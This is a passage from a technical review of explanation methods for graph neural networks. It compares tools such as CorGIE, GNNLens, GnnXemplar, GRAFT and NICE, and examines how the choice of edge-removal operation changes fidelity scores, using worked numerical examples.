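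Two papers can share few direct neighbours but most of their neighbours within two hops. Suppose paper a has links to h and p, paper b has links to h and q, and h has 20 further neighbours. If each paper is counted in its own neighbourhood, a and b share one of five papers within one hop, which gives a distance of 0.8. Within two hops they share 23 of 25, so the distance falls to 0.08. Liu and colleagues conjecture that the GAT separated the pair of papers they studied because the direct neighbours differed. One of those papers was misclassified, but they did not test the conjecture by changing that paper's neighbours.

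Five GNN researchers tried CorGIE for about 30 minutes each after a 40-minute demonstration. One selected the misclassified papers within a cluster on the Cora map. The network had given these papers the class of their direct neighbours, although their true classes varied. The papers had few links to those neighbours, and their features differed from one another more than usual. He concluded that they were on the boundary between classes and that more training would not help. All five researchers found the layout by hops intuitive, but some doubted they would use the view of individual features. Liu and colleagues call these results preliminary evidence. The sessions did not compare CorGIE with another tool or measure how often a diagnosis was right.

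Jin, Wang and colleagues (2020) designed *GNNLens* to find causes shared by many errors. They train two further networks, one that uses only each node's own features and one that uses the graph but replaces the features with a unique identifier for each node. The tool compares the predictions of these networks with those of the original. It also groups nodes by measures such as the share of neighbours with the same label and the distance to the nearest training node. Its maps are based on these measures, so nodes that appear close together have similar values for them but may not have similar embeddings.

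In the first case study, an expert examined a GCN that misclassified 677 of the 7,650 products in the Amazon Photo graph. Classes 0 and 7 both had few training nodes, but the GCN classified most of class 0 correctly and misclassified much of class 7. The difference was in the training nodes closest to each product. For 355 of 369 products in class 0, most of these nodes had the right label, while for 264 of 331 in class 7 they did not. The features did not help either, since the features-only network classified every class 7 training node correctly but every class 7 test node incorrectly. The expert suggested giving errors on class 7 more weight during training, but the case study does not test this.

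The second case study found likely errors in the data. A GAT trained on Cora-ML, a larger version of Cora, had classified a paper labelled "Neural Networks" as "Probabilistic Methods". The features-only network made the same prediction, and the paper contained the words "markov", "model" and "chain". Its title was "Equivalence of Linear Boltzmann Chains and Hidden Markov Models", and the expert decided that the label was wrong. The matching predictions show that the words are enough for a different network to reach the same result, but they do not prove that the GAT relied on those words.

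Both experts in the case studies were co-authors. Jin and colleagues also asked 12 outside experts to follow a demonstrated workflow and rate the tool from 1 to 5. The average ratings were 4.25 for identifying error patterns, 3.92 for analysing their causes and 3.67 for ease of learning and use. The lower score for causes is understandable, because the tool shows which circumstances accompany errors but does not test the effect of changing them.

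### What a flat map preserves

An embedding may have 64 or more numbers, so drawing it on a screen requires reducing it to two. InteractiveGNNExplainer offers three reduction methods that preserve different properties of the embeddings.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the two perpendicular directions in which the embeddings vary most and drops the others. Dropping directions never increases distances, so two nodes that are far apart on a PCA map are at least that far apart in the embedding space. But two nodes at the same point on the map may have very different embeddings. Suppose three papers have embeddings (4, 1, 0), (4, 1, 3) and (1, 1, 0), and PCA drops the third number. The first paper is 3 away from each of the others in the embedding space, but on the map it is at the same point as the second and 3 away from the third.

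The second method, t-SNE, aims to keep each node's nearest neighbours near it. (In this context, a neighbour is a node with a similar embedding, whether or not the two share an edge.) It turns the distance $d_{ij}$ between embeddings into a probability that node i would pick node j as a neighbour:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}.$$

It then moves the points around the map to make the corresponding probabilities there, q, as similar to p as possible. It measures the mismatch as the sum of p log(p/q) over all pairs. A pair with p = 0.1 placed far apart, with q = 0.001, adds 0.46 to the sum. A pair with p = 0.001 placed close together, with q = 0.1, changes it by only −0.005. Placing unrelated nodes together increases the sum only indirectly, because the q values must add up to 1. The method therefore gives a lot of weight to keeping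 neighbours together but little to how far apart unrelated groups are.

Cluster sizes on a t-SNE map are also unreliable. t-SNE chooses $\sigma_i$ separately for each node so that every node has about the same effective number of neighbours. If the nodes in one cluster are 0.1 apart and those in another are 1 apart, $\sigma_i$ is ten times larger in the second cluster and the probabilities are the same. t-SNE then draws the two clusters at about the same size.

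UMAP, the third method, also starts from each node's nearest neighbours and rescales distances locally, so it has the same problem with cluster sizes. Its cost function directly penalises placing unrelated nodes together, which often produces clearer gaps. Liu and colleagues chose it because it is fast and can show global structure. But the width of a gap still doesn't measure distance, and the arrangement of clusters can change with the settings and the starting layout.

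Some distortion is unavoidable with any method. The GAT in the CorGIE example outputs seven class probabilities for each Cora paper, and Liu and colleagues use these as the paper's embedding. Papers that the GAT classifies with complete confidence have a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere, so every pair of topics is equally far apart. A flat map cannot preserve these equal distances, because among any seven points in a plane, the largest distance is at least twice the smallest. A map of these papers must therefore make some topics look more closely related than others.

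The same example shows that colours can mislead too. Liu and colleagues coloured the papers by predicted topic and counted the separation of colours on the map among the signs that the GAT had done a good job. But the predicted topic is the one with the largest of the seven numbers in the embedding, so the colours would separate even if the GAT were wrong about every paper. Colouring the points by true topic would test how well the GAT had done.

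The simplest safeguard is to check any conclusion from a map against distances in the original embedding space, which CorGIE's plot of pairs makes possible. In an example with film viewers, Liu and colleagues chose two groups that were far apart on the map, and the plot showed that their embeddings were also far apart.

### Closeness and influence

Even exact distances between embeddings do not show which nodes influenced which. For example, suppose a one-layer network averages each node's features with those of its neighbours. Target t has features (2, 0), and its only neighbour u has (0, 6). Node u has two other neighbours, which also have features (0, 6). In a separate part of the graph, node s and its only neighbour both have features (1, 3). The network gives t and s the same embedding, (1, 3), although s cannot influence t. It gives u, which does influence t, a different embedding,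 (0.5, 4.5).

| Node | Embedding | Distance from t | Weight in t's embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | (1, 3) | 0 | 1/2 |
| u | (0.5, 4.5) | 1.58 | 1/2 |
| s | (1, 3) | 0 | 0 |

Node s has the same embedding as t, but no path connects them, so deleting s would not change t's embedding. Node u has an embedding farther from t's but supplies half of t's embedding. Setting the features of u to zero would change t's embedding from (1, 3) to (1, 0).

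In a citation network, linked papers often have similar embeddings, partly because the model averages over many of the same papers to compute them. The similarity may therefore come from a third paper that influenced both embeddings.

Closeness does show that the network treats two nodes alike. The last step from embedding to class scores is linear, so nodes with nearly identical embeddings get nearly identical scores. Node 1536's position near the Neural Networks cluster was therefore another way of displaying its prediction, not an explanation of it. Its move towards the Theory cluster after the edit adds little, because the prediction could not have changed without a change in the embedding.

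### GnnXemplar: a text rule for each group

Embeddings are better suited to grouping nodes that a network treats alike. *GNNXEMPLAR* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) chooses representative nodes, called exemplars, and uses a language model to write a rule for the nodes around each one. Together, the rules for a class form a global explanation. The selection uses distances between the full embeddings, so the distortions of a flat map do not affect it.

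For each training node u, the method finds the k training nodes that have the closest embeddings and the same predicted class. A node v then represents every u that has v on its list:

$$R(v) = \{u : v \in k\text{-NN}(u)\}.$$

The best set A of a given size is the one that represents the largest share of the training nodes $V_{tr}$:

$$\Pi(A) = \frac{\big|\bigcup_{v\in A} R(v)\big|}{|V_{tr}|}.$$

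Finding the set of exemplars with the best coverage is NP-hard, so GnnXemplar adds one exemplar at a time, choosing the one that represents the most new nodes. Suppose candidate a represents papers 1 to 4, b represents papers 3 to 5, and c represents papers 5 and 6. The method picks a first, then c, because c adds two papers and b adds only one. This greedy procedure reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage for a given number of exemplars. In the experiments, k is 5, and the search stops once the exemplars represent 95% of the training nodes.

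To write a rule, the language model receives summaries of 50 nodes that the exemplar represents and 50 that it does not, with 40% of each held back for validation. Each summary contains the node's features, the share of nodes at each hop that the network assigns to each class, and the average difference between the exemplar's features and those of the nodes at each hop. The language model writes a short Python function that returns true or false for a node. It then receives the cases where the function was wrong and revises the function until it is right for 95% of the validation nodes or five rounds have passed. The language model then translates the function into a sentence. A node fits the explanation of a class if it satisfies the rule of at least one exemplar in that class.

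One explanation for the Cora class "Rule Learning" is that its papers contain terms such as "inductive logic programming" or "hypothesis space", that the papers one and two hops away are mostly about rule learning, or both. Armgaan and colleagues measured how well such rules agree with the network's predictions, which they call fidelity, on eight datasets. Precision is the share of nodes satisfying a class's rules that the network also puts in that class, and recall is the share of nodes the network puts in the class that satisfy its rules.

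| Dataset | Rule agreement | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Citeseer | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| WikiCS | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Amazon-ratings | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Questions | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Minesweeper | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| BA-Shapes | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Three competing methods, designed to explain networks that classify whole graphs, did much worse. On many datasets they ran out of memory or produced no usable rule. The rules they did produce had an agreement of at most 0.56, which is hardly better than accepting every node. On Citeseer, one competitor had an agreement of 0.50, a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 1.00, the same result as accepting every node if half of the test nodes belong to the class.

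Most of the other figures also fit a test with equal numbers of nodes inside and outside the class. If so, precision would be lower on the whole graph. On Cora, the figures imply that a class's rules accept about 14% of the papers outside the class. In a set of 700 papers, with 100 in each of seven topics, the rules for one topic would accept 82 of its own papers and about 87 others, so precision would be just under 50%. On WikiCS, by contrast, the rules are almost always right when they apply but miss 42% of the nodes in the class.

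The choice of exemplars and the repeated revisions both help. Agreement fell when Armgaan and colleagues chose exemplars at random or used the language model's first attempt without revising it. The method also worked for three kinds of network on Cora, with agreement of 0.77 for GraphSAGE, 0.79 for a GCN and 0.83 for a GAT.

In a user study, 60 people with backgrounds in computer science or engineering each compared five pairs of explanations, one a text and the other a drawing of a subgraph. They preferred the text in 200 of 300 comparisons, and 45 of the 60 chose it more often than the drawing. The preference was weakest, at 36 to 24, for a question that deliberately used a small, simple subgraph. Armgaan and colleagues left node features out of the texts so that the drawings would not be at a disadvantage. The result therefore applies only to explanations of structure. The study also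 measured only which format people preferred. Having them predict what the network does with a new node would be a better test of understanding.

### GRAFT: average feature contributions

*GRAFT* (Sahoo and Mishra, 2026) also starts from representative nodes, but uses them to rank the input features that matter for each class. It first picks the node closest to the average embedding of the class, then repeatedly adds the node farthest from those already chosen until it has ten.

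GRAFT's selection favours unusual nodes, while GnnXemplar's favours typical ones. Suppose five nodes have one-number embeddings of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10. Their average is 3.2, so GRAFT picks 3 first and then 10. With k = 1, GnnXemplar would never pick 10, because no node has it as its nearest neighbour. Including unusual nodes can reveal behaviour that typical nodes do not show. However, GRAFT's average gives the same weight to each of the ten nodes it selects, even if one represents a hundred others and another only itself.

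For each representative node e, GRAFT computes Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zero and averages their absolute values:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{|E_c|}\sum_{e\in E_c} |\mathrm{IG}_e|.$$

$E_c$ is the set of representative nodes for class c. Sahoo and Mishra's formula for $\mathrm{IG}_e$ moves only the node's own features from zero to their actual values. Words in neighbouring papers therefore get no contribution of their own, so the ranking cannot show whether the network relies on a word in the target paper or in its neighbours.

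Taking absolute values also removes the sign of each contribution. A word that contributes 0.5 to the class score of one paper and −0.5 to that of another gets an average of 0.5, the same as a word that contributes 0.5 to both. Sahoo and Mishra state that the averages for a class add up to the mean difference in score between its representative nodes and the baseline. This is true only if no contribution is negative. If a paper has contributions of 3 and −2, the difference in score is 1, but the absolute values add up to 5.

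To test the rankings, Sahoo and Mishra added an artificial feature to 95% of the nodes in one class and 5% of the other nodes, and retrained the network. GRAFT ranked this feature among the top three for the class in all 11 combinations of dataset and network, and first in nine of them. GRAFT could therefore help a developer notice that a network relies on an accidental feature of the data. However, Sahoo and Mishra acknowledge that a list of the most frequent features in the class would also include the artificial feature. A stricter test would add an equally frequent feature that the network cannot use and check that GRAFT leaves it out.

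The planted feature also appeared in 29 of the 44 rankings for other classes. Sahoo and Mishra attribute this to some reliance on the feature beyond the target class. GRAFT's selection of unusual nodes and its use of absolute values may also contribute. A node outside the target class that has the feature is likely to have an unusual embedding, so GRAFT is likely to select it. With absolute values, a strong negative contribution from the feature would then count as high importance.

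Frequency lists are strong competitors in other tests too. Sahoo and Mishra kept only the 20 top features for each class and measured the accuracy that remained:

| Dataset and network | GRAFT | Most frequent features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| PubMed, GraphSAGE | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Coauthor-CS, GraphSAGE | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| Computers, GraphSAGE | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
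| Squirrel, GAT | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

GRAFT has a clear advantage on PubMed and Computers but almost none on Cora, and it does slightly worse on Coauthor-CS. Where the results are similar, the test does not show whether GRAFT has found what the network uses or just what is common in the class.

The rankings also vary between networks trained from different random seeds. On Cora, the average overlap between two lists of 20 features corresponds to about 19 shared features for GCNs but only nine for GATs. A single ranking is therefore not a reliable finding about the data, as was also the case with GNAN's distance curves for the protein graph. Sahoo and Mishra report perfect reproducibility for their way of selecting nodes, but they kept the trained network fixed and the procedure has no random steps, so it was bound to give the same result every time.

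GRAFT can also pass the top 15 features to a language model, which writes a rule for the class. Annotators rated 34 of these rules highly, with average accuracy ratings between 4.38 and 4.79 out of 5. Over 93% of all ratings were 4 or 5, so the study provides little evidence about which rules are better than others.

### Predicting the output and describing the computation

A rule can agree with a network on every test node without describing how the network works. Suppose a network recognises papers on genetic algorithms only by the word "crossover", and papers containing this word are nearly always surrounded by other papers on genetic algorithms. The rule "most neighbours are about genetic algorithms" will then usually agree with the network. But replacing the neighbours with papers on another topic changes the rule's answer without changing the network's.

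A more specific problem with GnnXemplar's rules is that many of them depend on the classes that the network predicts for a node's neighbours. A message-passing network has no access to those predictions when it classifies the node. It computes them separately, from receptive fields that overlap with the node's own, and this overlap alone can make a rule based on them a good predictor. Armgaan and colleagues do not compare their rules with the simplest rule of this kind, which assigns each node the most common predicted class among its neighbours. On a citation network, that rule might already agree with most of the GNN's predictions.

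A rule that joins two conditions with "or" can also contain a condition that doesn't improve the prediction. In the Rule Learning example, nearly all the agreement might come from the neighbours, and the keywords would then only add detail. Removing each condition in turn and measuring the agreement again would show which ones matter.

The Questions dataset links users of a question-and-answer site, and the network predicts which users stay active. Inactive users mostly have links to active ones, but GnnXemplar's rule for the inactive class describes users surrounded by other inactive users. Armgaan and colleagues found that the network predicted many of those active neighbours to be inactive too, so the rule revealed a pattern of errors that the true labels would not have suggested. They conclude that the network has wrongly learned that inactive users have inactive neighbours. This is possible,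 but the pattern could also arise because any network that averages over neighbours tends to give linked nodes similar predictions. Changing the neighbours' features and rerunning the network would help distinguish the two explanations.

Armgaan and colleagues accept that their embedding-only method cannot explain in detail how the network reaches its decisions. Testing a rule on edited graphs would at least show whether it holds when its conditions change. For example, three of node 1536's four neighbours originally had the predicted class Neural Networks, so the rule "same class as most neighbours" gave the same answer as the GCN. Removing node 2580 left two of three neighbours in that class. Unless the edit also changed those neighbours' predictions, the rule would still give Neural Networks, but the GCN switched to Theory.

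## What it means to remove an edge

Deletion fidelity measures how much the output changes when we remove an explanation's edges. In most graph neural networks, we can remove an edge in more than one way, and the method we choose can change whether the edge appears to support the predicted class or count against it.

In the four-paper linear network, for example, the links are v–a, v–b and b–c. The network averages each paper's value with its neighbours' values twice, and gives the target v a score of 0.6. Suppose we want to know how the link v–b affects that score.

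Structural deletion takes the link out of the graph and reruns the network. Paper v now averages over two papers, itself and a, instead of three:

- first layer at v: (−1.8 + 3.6) / 2 = 0.9
- first layer at a: (3.6 − 1.8) / 2 = 0.9
- second layer at v: (0.9 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.9

Message suppression leaves the link in the graph and sets the messages that cross it to zero. Paper v still divides by three:

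- first layer at v: (−1.8 + 3.6 + 0) / 3 = 0.6
- first layer at a: (3.6 − 1.8) / 2 = 0.9
- second layer at v: (0.6 + 0.9 + 0) / 3 = 0.5

The score rises by 0.3 under structural deletion and falls by 0.1 under message suppression, so the same link seems to count against the class in the first case and for it in the second. Splitting the score among walks shows where the difference comes from.

| Walk | Original | Structural deletion | Message suppression |
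|---|---|---|---|
| v → v → v | −0.2 | −0.45 | −0.2 |
| a → v → v | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| v → a → v | −0.3 | −0.45 | −0.3 |
| a → a → v | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| the four walks that cross v–b | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Structural deletion and message suppression both remove the 0.1 that arrived over the link. Structural deletion also raises the weights on all the other walks, which adds 0.4, all of it from the features of v and a. The two operations still disagree with a GCN's own degree weights instead of plain averages. Structural deletion then raises the score from 0.80 to 0.90, while message suppression lowers it to 0.72.

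Both results are correct, but they measure different things. Structural deletion shows what the network would predict if the citation did not exist, while message suppression shows how much the existing prediction depends on the messages passed along it. Di Mauro and colleagues do not favour either operation in general, but they object to fidelity scores that do not state which one they use.

### When the two operations agree

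Di Mauro and colleagues prove that structural deletion and message suppression give the same output if, in every layer, adding a message of zero does not change the pooled result and the weight on each remaining message does not depend on which other edges exist. The proof goes layer by layer. Both operations start from the same features, so the remaining edges carry the same messages in the first layer. The two conditions then ensure that each node ends the layer with the same vector under both operations, and the argument repeats for the next layer.

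A GIN meets both conditions because it adds up its neighbours' vectors with a weight of 1 each. If the four papers sum their messages instead of averaging them, the score of v is 4.5, and it falls to 3.6 whether we delete v–b or suppress its message. A GCN fails the condition on weights because removing an edge changes the degrees. GATv2 fails it too, because its softmax makes the weights of the neighbours present sum to 1. In the earlier attention example, deleting neighbour a raised the class score by 3.28, but suppressing its message would raise it by only 0.67. A network that averages its messages fails the other condition because a message set to zero still counts in the denominator.

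To see how far apart the operations can get, Di Mauro and colleagues built small untrained networks and tried every possible set of removed edges on one irregular graph. They recorded the largest difference in any class score:

| Network | Ignores zero messages | Weights independent of other edges | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | yes | yes | 0 |
| GraphSAGE with a sum | yes | yes | 0 |
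| GraphSAGE with a mean | no | yes | 0.41 |
| GCN | yes | no | 0.61 |
| GATv2 | yes | no | 0.72 |

The two GraphSAGE networks share the same random starting weights, so the 0.41 comes only from replacing the sum with a mean.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because two violations can cancel out. For example, a layer that takes the mean of its messages but also multiplies each one by the number of incoming edges computes a plain sum. None of the common networks works this way.

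For networks that sum weighted messages, the first-layer difference at node v is

$$\Delta_v = \sum_{u\ \text{remaining}} \big(c'_{uv} - c_{uv}\big)\,\psi(x_u, x_v),$$

where $c_{uv}$ is the weight on the message from u before the deletion and $c'_{uv}$ is the weight after it. The removed edges do not appear in the sum. In the example, the weights on v and a rise from 1/3 to 1/2, which gives (1/6)(−1.8) + (1/6)(3.6) = 0.3, the gap between 0.9 and 0.6 at v in the first layer. A large change in the weights does not have to produce a large gap, because the reweighted messages can have opposite signs and cancel.

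### Crossing how a ranking is built with how it is scored

An explainer that perturbs the network also has to choose an operation, before anyone scores its explanation. We can see the consequences by ranking the three links of the example by how much the score falls when each one is removed alone:

| Link | Fall under structural deletion | Fall under message suppression |
|---|---|---|
| v–a | 0.75 | 0.70 |
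| v–b | −0.30 | 0.10 |
| b–c | −0.10 | −0.10 |

Both rankings start with v–a, but structural deletion puts b–c second and message suppression puts v–b second. Now suppose an evaluator removes the top two links of each ranking together:

| Ranking built with | Fall, scored by structural deletion | Fall, scored by message suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Structural deletion (v–a, b–c) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Message suppression (v–a, v–b) | 2.4 | 0.8 |

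The ranking built with message suppression does better in both tests, by 1.8 under structural deletion but only 0.2 under message suppression. It does better under structural deletion because removing v–a and v–b together leaves v with only its own features, which count heavily against the class. Removing one link at a time could not reveal this. A ranking built with one operation therefore may not do best when tested with that operation, and experiments are needed to find out whether it usually does.

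Di Mauro and colleagues ran this comparison with Integrated Gradients. They attached a gate to every arc (one direction of an edge), gradually raised all the gates from 0 to 1, and accumulated the slope of the class score with respect to each gate. In the structural version, the gate acts before the network computes its degrees or attention weights. In the message version, it multiplies the finished message. They removed the top 10% to 50% of the arcs in steps of 10% under each operation, and measured the area under the curve of the class score as it fell.

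The study covers nine datasets, four artificial and five real, and three kinds of network. For each combination of dataset and network, the researchers trained 40 models (two, three, four and five layers, with ten random seeds each) and explained up to 50 test graphs per model. GIN served as a control on all nine datasets, and its results under the two operations differed by at most 0.00001. The theorem guarantees this agreement, so the result mainly confirms that the code implements both operations correctly.

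Eleven combinations of GCN or GATv2 with a dataset were usable. The team excluded the Tox21 networks because they predicted nearly the same class for every molecule. In 10 of the 11 combinations, the difference between the two rankings depended on the scoring operation, in the same direction for all ten seeds. In nine of those 10, each ranking had the larger area when scored with its own operation. The table gives the matching ranking's lead in seven of the 11 cases, with a negative number where the other ranking had the larger area.

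| Dataset and network | Lead of the structural ranking under structural deletion | Lead of the message ranking under message suppression |
|---|---|---|
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.49 | 1.63 |
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| SPMotif, GCN | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.11 | 1.24 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.55 | 0.29 |
| BACE, GATv2 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| MUTAG, GATv2 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

The curves run from 0 to 50% of the arcs, so doubling a lead gives the average difference in the class score. On BA-MultiShapes, the matching ranking lowers the score by about 3 more than its rival on average, enough to change the odds of the class relative to another by a factor of 20. For GATv2 on MUTAG, the difference is only about 0.3. On Synth-Dist, where the class depends on the distance between two planted houses, the message ranking is better under both operations. BA-2Motifs is the only case without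 a clear dependence, and its estimate is positive in two-layer networks and negative in deeper ones.

As expected, a ranking tends to do well under the operation used to build it, since the gates measure the effect of that operation. The size of the leads matters more, because many are large enough to affect a comparison of explainers. A benchmark that scores every explainer by structural deletion may favour those that also use structural deletion internally, even if the others describe the flow of messages correctly.

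The result also depends on which output the evaluator uses. Di Mauro and colleagues repeated the analysis with the gap between the predicted class and the rest, and then with the predicted probability. With the gap, nine combinations showed a dependence, and each ranking won under its own operation in eight. With the probability, the counts were ten and nine. These totals hardly changed from the original analysis, but the exceptions were different. On SPMotif the dependence disappeared for both alternative outputs, while on BA-2Motifs it appeared for the probability.

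Removing whole edges instead of single arcs changes the results again. In the four-paper example, suppressing only the message from v to b raises the score to 0.8, because that message carries v's negative features to b, from which they return to v. Suppressing only the message from b to v lowers the score to 0.5. A ranking of edges has to combine these two directions, which a ranking of arcs can separate. When the researchers added up the scores of the two arcs and removed them together, the results depended on the removal operation in all 11 combinations, and each ranking performed best under its own operation.

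### GNNExplainer under both operations

GNNExplainer is also affected, because its implementation in PyTorch Geometric, a widely used software library, builds explanations by weakening messages. It multiplies each message by its mask value after the network has computed the degree weights. Di Mauro and colleagues scored GNNExplainer's unchanged rankings under both message suppression and structural deletion. The scores differed clearly in 7 of the 11 combinations, with suppression giving the higher deletion fidelity in five and structural deletion in two. On BA-2Motifs, suppression gave a higher fidelity than structural deletion for the class score but a lower one for the probability.

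They also built a second version whose mask acts before the degrees or attention weights are computed, and repeated the full comparison. Each version did best under its own operation in only 4 of the 11 combinations, compared with 9 for Integrated Gradients. On BA-MultiShapes, each version did worse than the other under its own operation.

Unstable masks may explain part of this difference. Each mask came from 100 optimisation steps, with five restarts per graph. Restarts on the same graph often gave weakly correlated rankings, and a separate trial with up to 1,600 steps did not produce stable rankings either. Di Mauro and colleagues therefore treat the GNNExplainer results as exploratory. The finding that one fixed ranking gets two different scores is more reliable, because it compares the same ranking with itself.

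Other explainers use operations that the study did not include in its crossed comparisons. SubgraphX sets node features to zero, which leaves the degrees unchanged but still lets those nodes pass on what they receive from others. The study compares SubgraphX with GNNExplainer only under structural deletion. With the same number of arcs removed, GNNExplainer's choices changed the predicted class more often in seven of nine combinations, and the results for the other two were unclear. The researchers decline to rank the explainers on this basis, and their main result supports that decision.

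### What the study leaves open for node predictions

All nine tasks were graph classification. The proof also applies to node predictions by a GIN, because it shows that each node gets the same vector under both operations. How much the choice of operation matters for node predictions by a GCN or GATv2 remains untested. The evidence on GATv2 is limited even for whole graphs, since all three usable datasets consist of molecules.

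There is reason to expect structural deletion and message suppression to give systematically different results in citation networks, where neighbours tend to resemble the target. Suppose a paper and its four neighbours all have a feature score of 2, and a single layer averages them to give a class score of 2. If we delete two neighbours, the average of the remaining three is still 2, so deletion fidelity is zero. If we suppress their messages but still divide by five, the score falls to 6/5 = 1.2. The same two neighbours therefore appear unnecessary under structural deletion but supply 40% of the score under message suppression.

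The number of links should matter too. With averaging, removing one of two neighbours raises the remaining weights by 50%, from 1/3 to 1/2, while removing one of 100 raises them by 1%. Single-edge removals should therefore differ most for papers with few links. Removing half the links of a well-connected paper would still nearly double the remaining weights.

Sufficiency fidelity has the same ambiguity, although the study measures only deletion. If we keep only the link v–a in the four-paper example, the score is 0.9 with structural deletion and 0.5 with message suppression. The change is then −0.3 or 0.1. Only the first would suggest that the discarded links had been lowering the score.

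Di Mauro and colleagues also note that their study was not fully planned in advance, since they chose the class score as the main output and added datasets after discarding an earlier run. They caution that the number of combinations with an effect does not show how common the effect is elsewhere. They recommend reporting each fidelity score with the operation, the output, the target class and the unit of removal, and reporting both operations when the question doesn't determine which one to use.

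### Graphs unlike the training data

A second problem, whichever operation is chosen, is that the remaining input may be unlike anything the network was trained on. A large fall in the output could mean that the prediction depended on the removed edges, or only that the network behaves erratically on unfamiliar input. Structural deletion can leave a molecule with a chemically impossible structure. Message suppression keeps the graph but produces unfamiliar values inside the network. In the four-paper example, the weights at each node always add up to 1 without suppression, but with it the messages reaching v have a total weight of only 2/3.

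The problem may be milder for structural deletion in citation networks, since a paper that loses half its links still looks like a paper with few links. It is worse for sufficiency fidelity, which often requires removing nearly everything.

Di Mauro and colleagues mention three remedies from earlier work, each of which changes what the score measures. GInX-Eval retrains the network on graphs with edges removed, so that such graphs are no longer unfamiliar, but the score then describes a different network. In the earlier genetic algorithms example, the original network relied on the survey and not on the three linked papers on the topic. If we remove the survey links everywhere and retrain, the new network can learn to use the three papers and may be just as accurate, which would make the survey look unimportant. Retraining tests whether the data left in the graph still contain enough information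 to predict the class.

Robust Fidelity removes a random part of the selected edges, repeats this and averages the results. The network stays the same and the graphs stay closer to the originals, but the average no longer measures the effect of removing the whole explanation. Suppose an explanation consists of two edges, and we remove each independently with probability one half. If either edge is enough for a prediction score of 1, the score falls to 0 only when both are removed, so the average fall is 0.25. If both edges are needed, the score falls to 0 when at least one is removed, so the average fall is 0.75. Removing both edges every time gives a fall of 1 in each case. Partial removal can therefore distinguish redundant edges from edges that are needed together, but the low average for redundant edges is easy to mistake for a sign of a bad explanation.

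F-Fidelity fine-tunes the network, continuing its training instead of starting again. The fine-tuned network will usually be closer to the original than a retrained one, but it is still a different network and may have become less dependent on the edges that the explanation names. Comparing the original and fine-tuned networks' predictions on intact graphs would help, but matching predictions would not prove that both networks use the same edges.

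Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) take retraining further in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They train new networks with a penalty on the gradients at nodes that an explanation marks as irrelevant, then test them on graphs with different properties, such as heavier molecules. An explainer's score is the percentage improvement in test accuracy relative to a network trained without the penalty. If accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.66, the score is 10%.

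Explanations do well on this test when they identify the real causes of a label, so an explanation can fail because it is faithful to the original network. If that network relies on an accidental feature of the training data, an accurate explanation will identify that feature, and a new network guided by the explanation will do badly on other data. Zhang and colleagues say explicitly that they want to measure causal relevance, not agreement with a model's predictions. Their method covers only predictions about whole graphs.

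### Replacing a message with noise

*NICE* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to masking itself. Multiplying a message by a mask value between 0 and 1 makes it shorter, so the network receives weaker signals as well as less information. If one edge carries 10% of the total squared length of the messages in a layer, halving the length of its message lowers that total by 7.5%. Even when Luo and colleagues set the masks from the annotated correct explanations, the messages were shorter than in the original network, and the gap persisted or grew in deeper layers.

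According to the paper's theorem, the shrinkage builds up with depth. The calculation is clearly right for the masks within one layer, but masking can also make later messages larger. For example, a node that adds messages of 3 and −2 passes on 1, but if we mask the −2, it passes on 3. The paper's measurements are therefore better evidence that shrinkage is common in trained networks than the theorem is.

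NICE replaces the missing part of a message with noise of the same length:

$$\tilde m = \sqrt{\rho}\,m + \sqrt{1-\rho}\;\varepsilon.$$

Here m is the original message, ρ is the share to keep and ε is a vector with the same length as m and a random direction. The message is intact at ρ = 1 and pure noise at ρ = 0. For example, the message (3, 4) has length 5, so the noise could be (0, 5) or (−4, 3). Because the random direction averages to zero, the expected squared length of the noisy message is ρ·25 + (1 − ρ)·25 = 25 for every ρ. A mask of 0.25 would instead shorten the message to (0.75, 1), with length 1.25.

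NICE searches for the smallest amount of restored messages that keeps the original prediction under many random draws. It then scores each edge by how much restoring it reduced the prediction loss. NICE builds explanations rather than measuring their fidelity, but a fidelity test could use the same replacement. That test would show the effect of a neighbour sending meaningless information at full strength, rather than sending nothing or not existing.

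Luo and colleagues compared masking and noise on two molecular tasks about rings. They applied each operation once with the annotated explanation and once with a random one of the same size. They then measured how much the prediction deteriorated, on a normalised scale where lower is better.

| Task | Operation | Annotated explanation | Random explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting rings | masking | 0.57 | 0.59 |
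| Counting rings | noise | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Largest ring | masking | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Largest ring | noise | 0.14 | 0.13 |

They count the lower figures for noise as a success because the prediction stays closer to the original whichever explanation they use. But a test of explanations has to separate good ones from random ones, and with noise, the random explanation preserves the prediction about as well as the annotated one on both tasks. The table doesn't show whether this is because the network does not rely on the annotated atoms or because this amount of noise disturbs it too little to reveal a difference.

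Noise can also differ from the messages the model saw in training, even when its length matches theirs. Messages that come out of a ReLU contain no negative numbers, but a random vector nearly always contains some. NICE recovered more of the annotated structure than nine other methods on average over eight datasets, but this result measures plausibility, and all eight tasks classify whole graphs rather than nodes.

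### A fidelity test on node predictions

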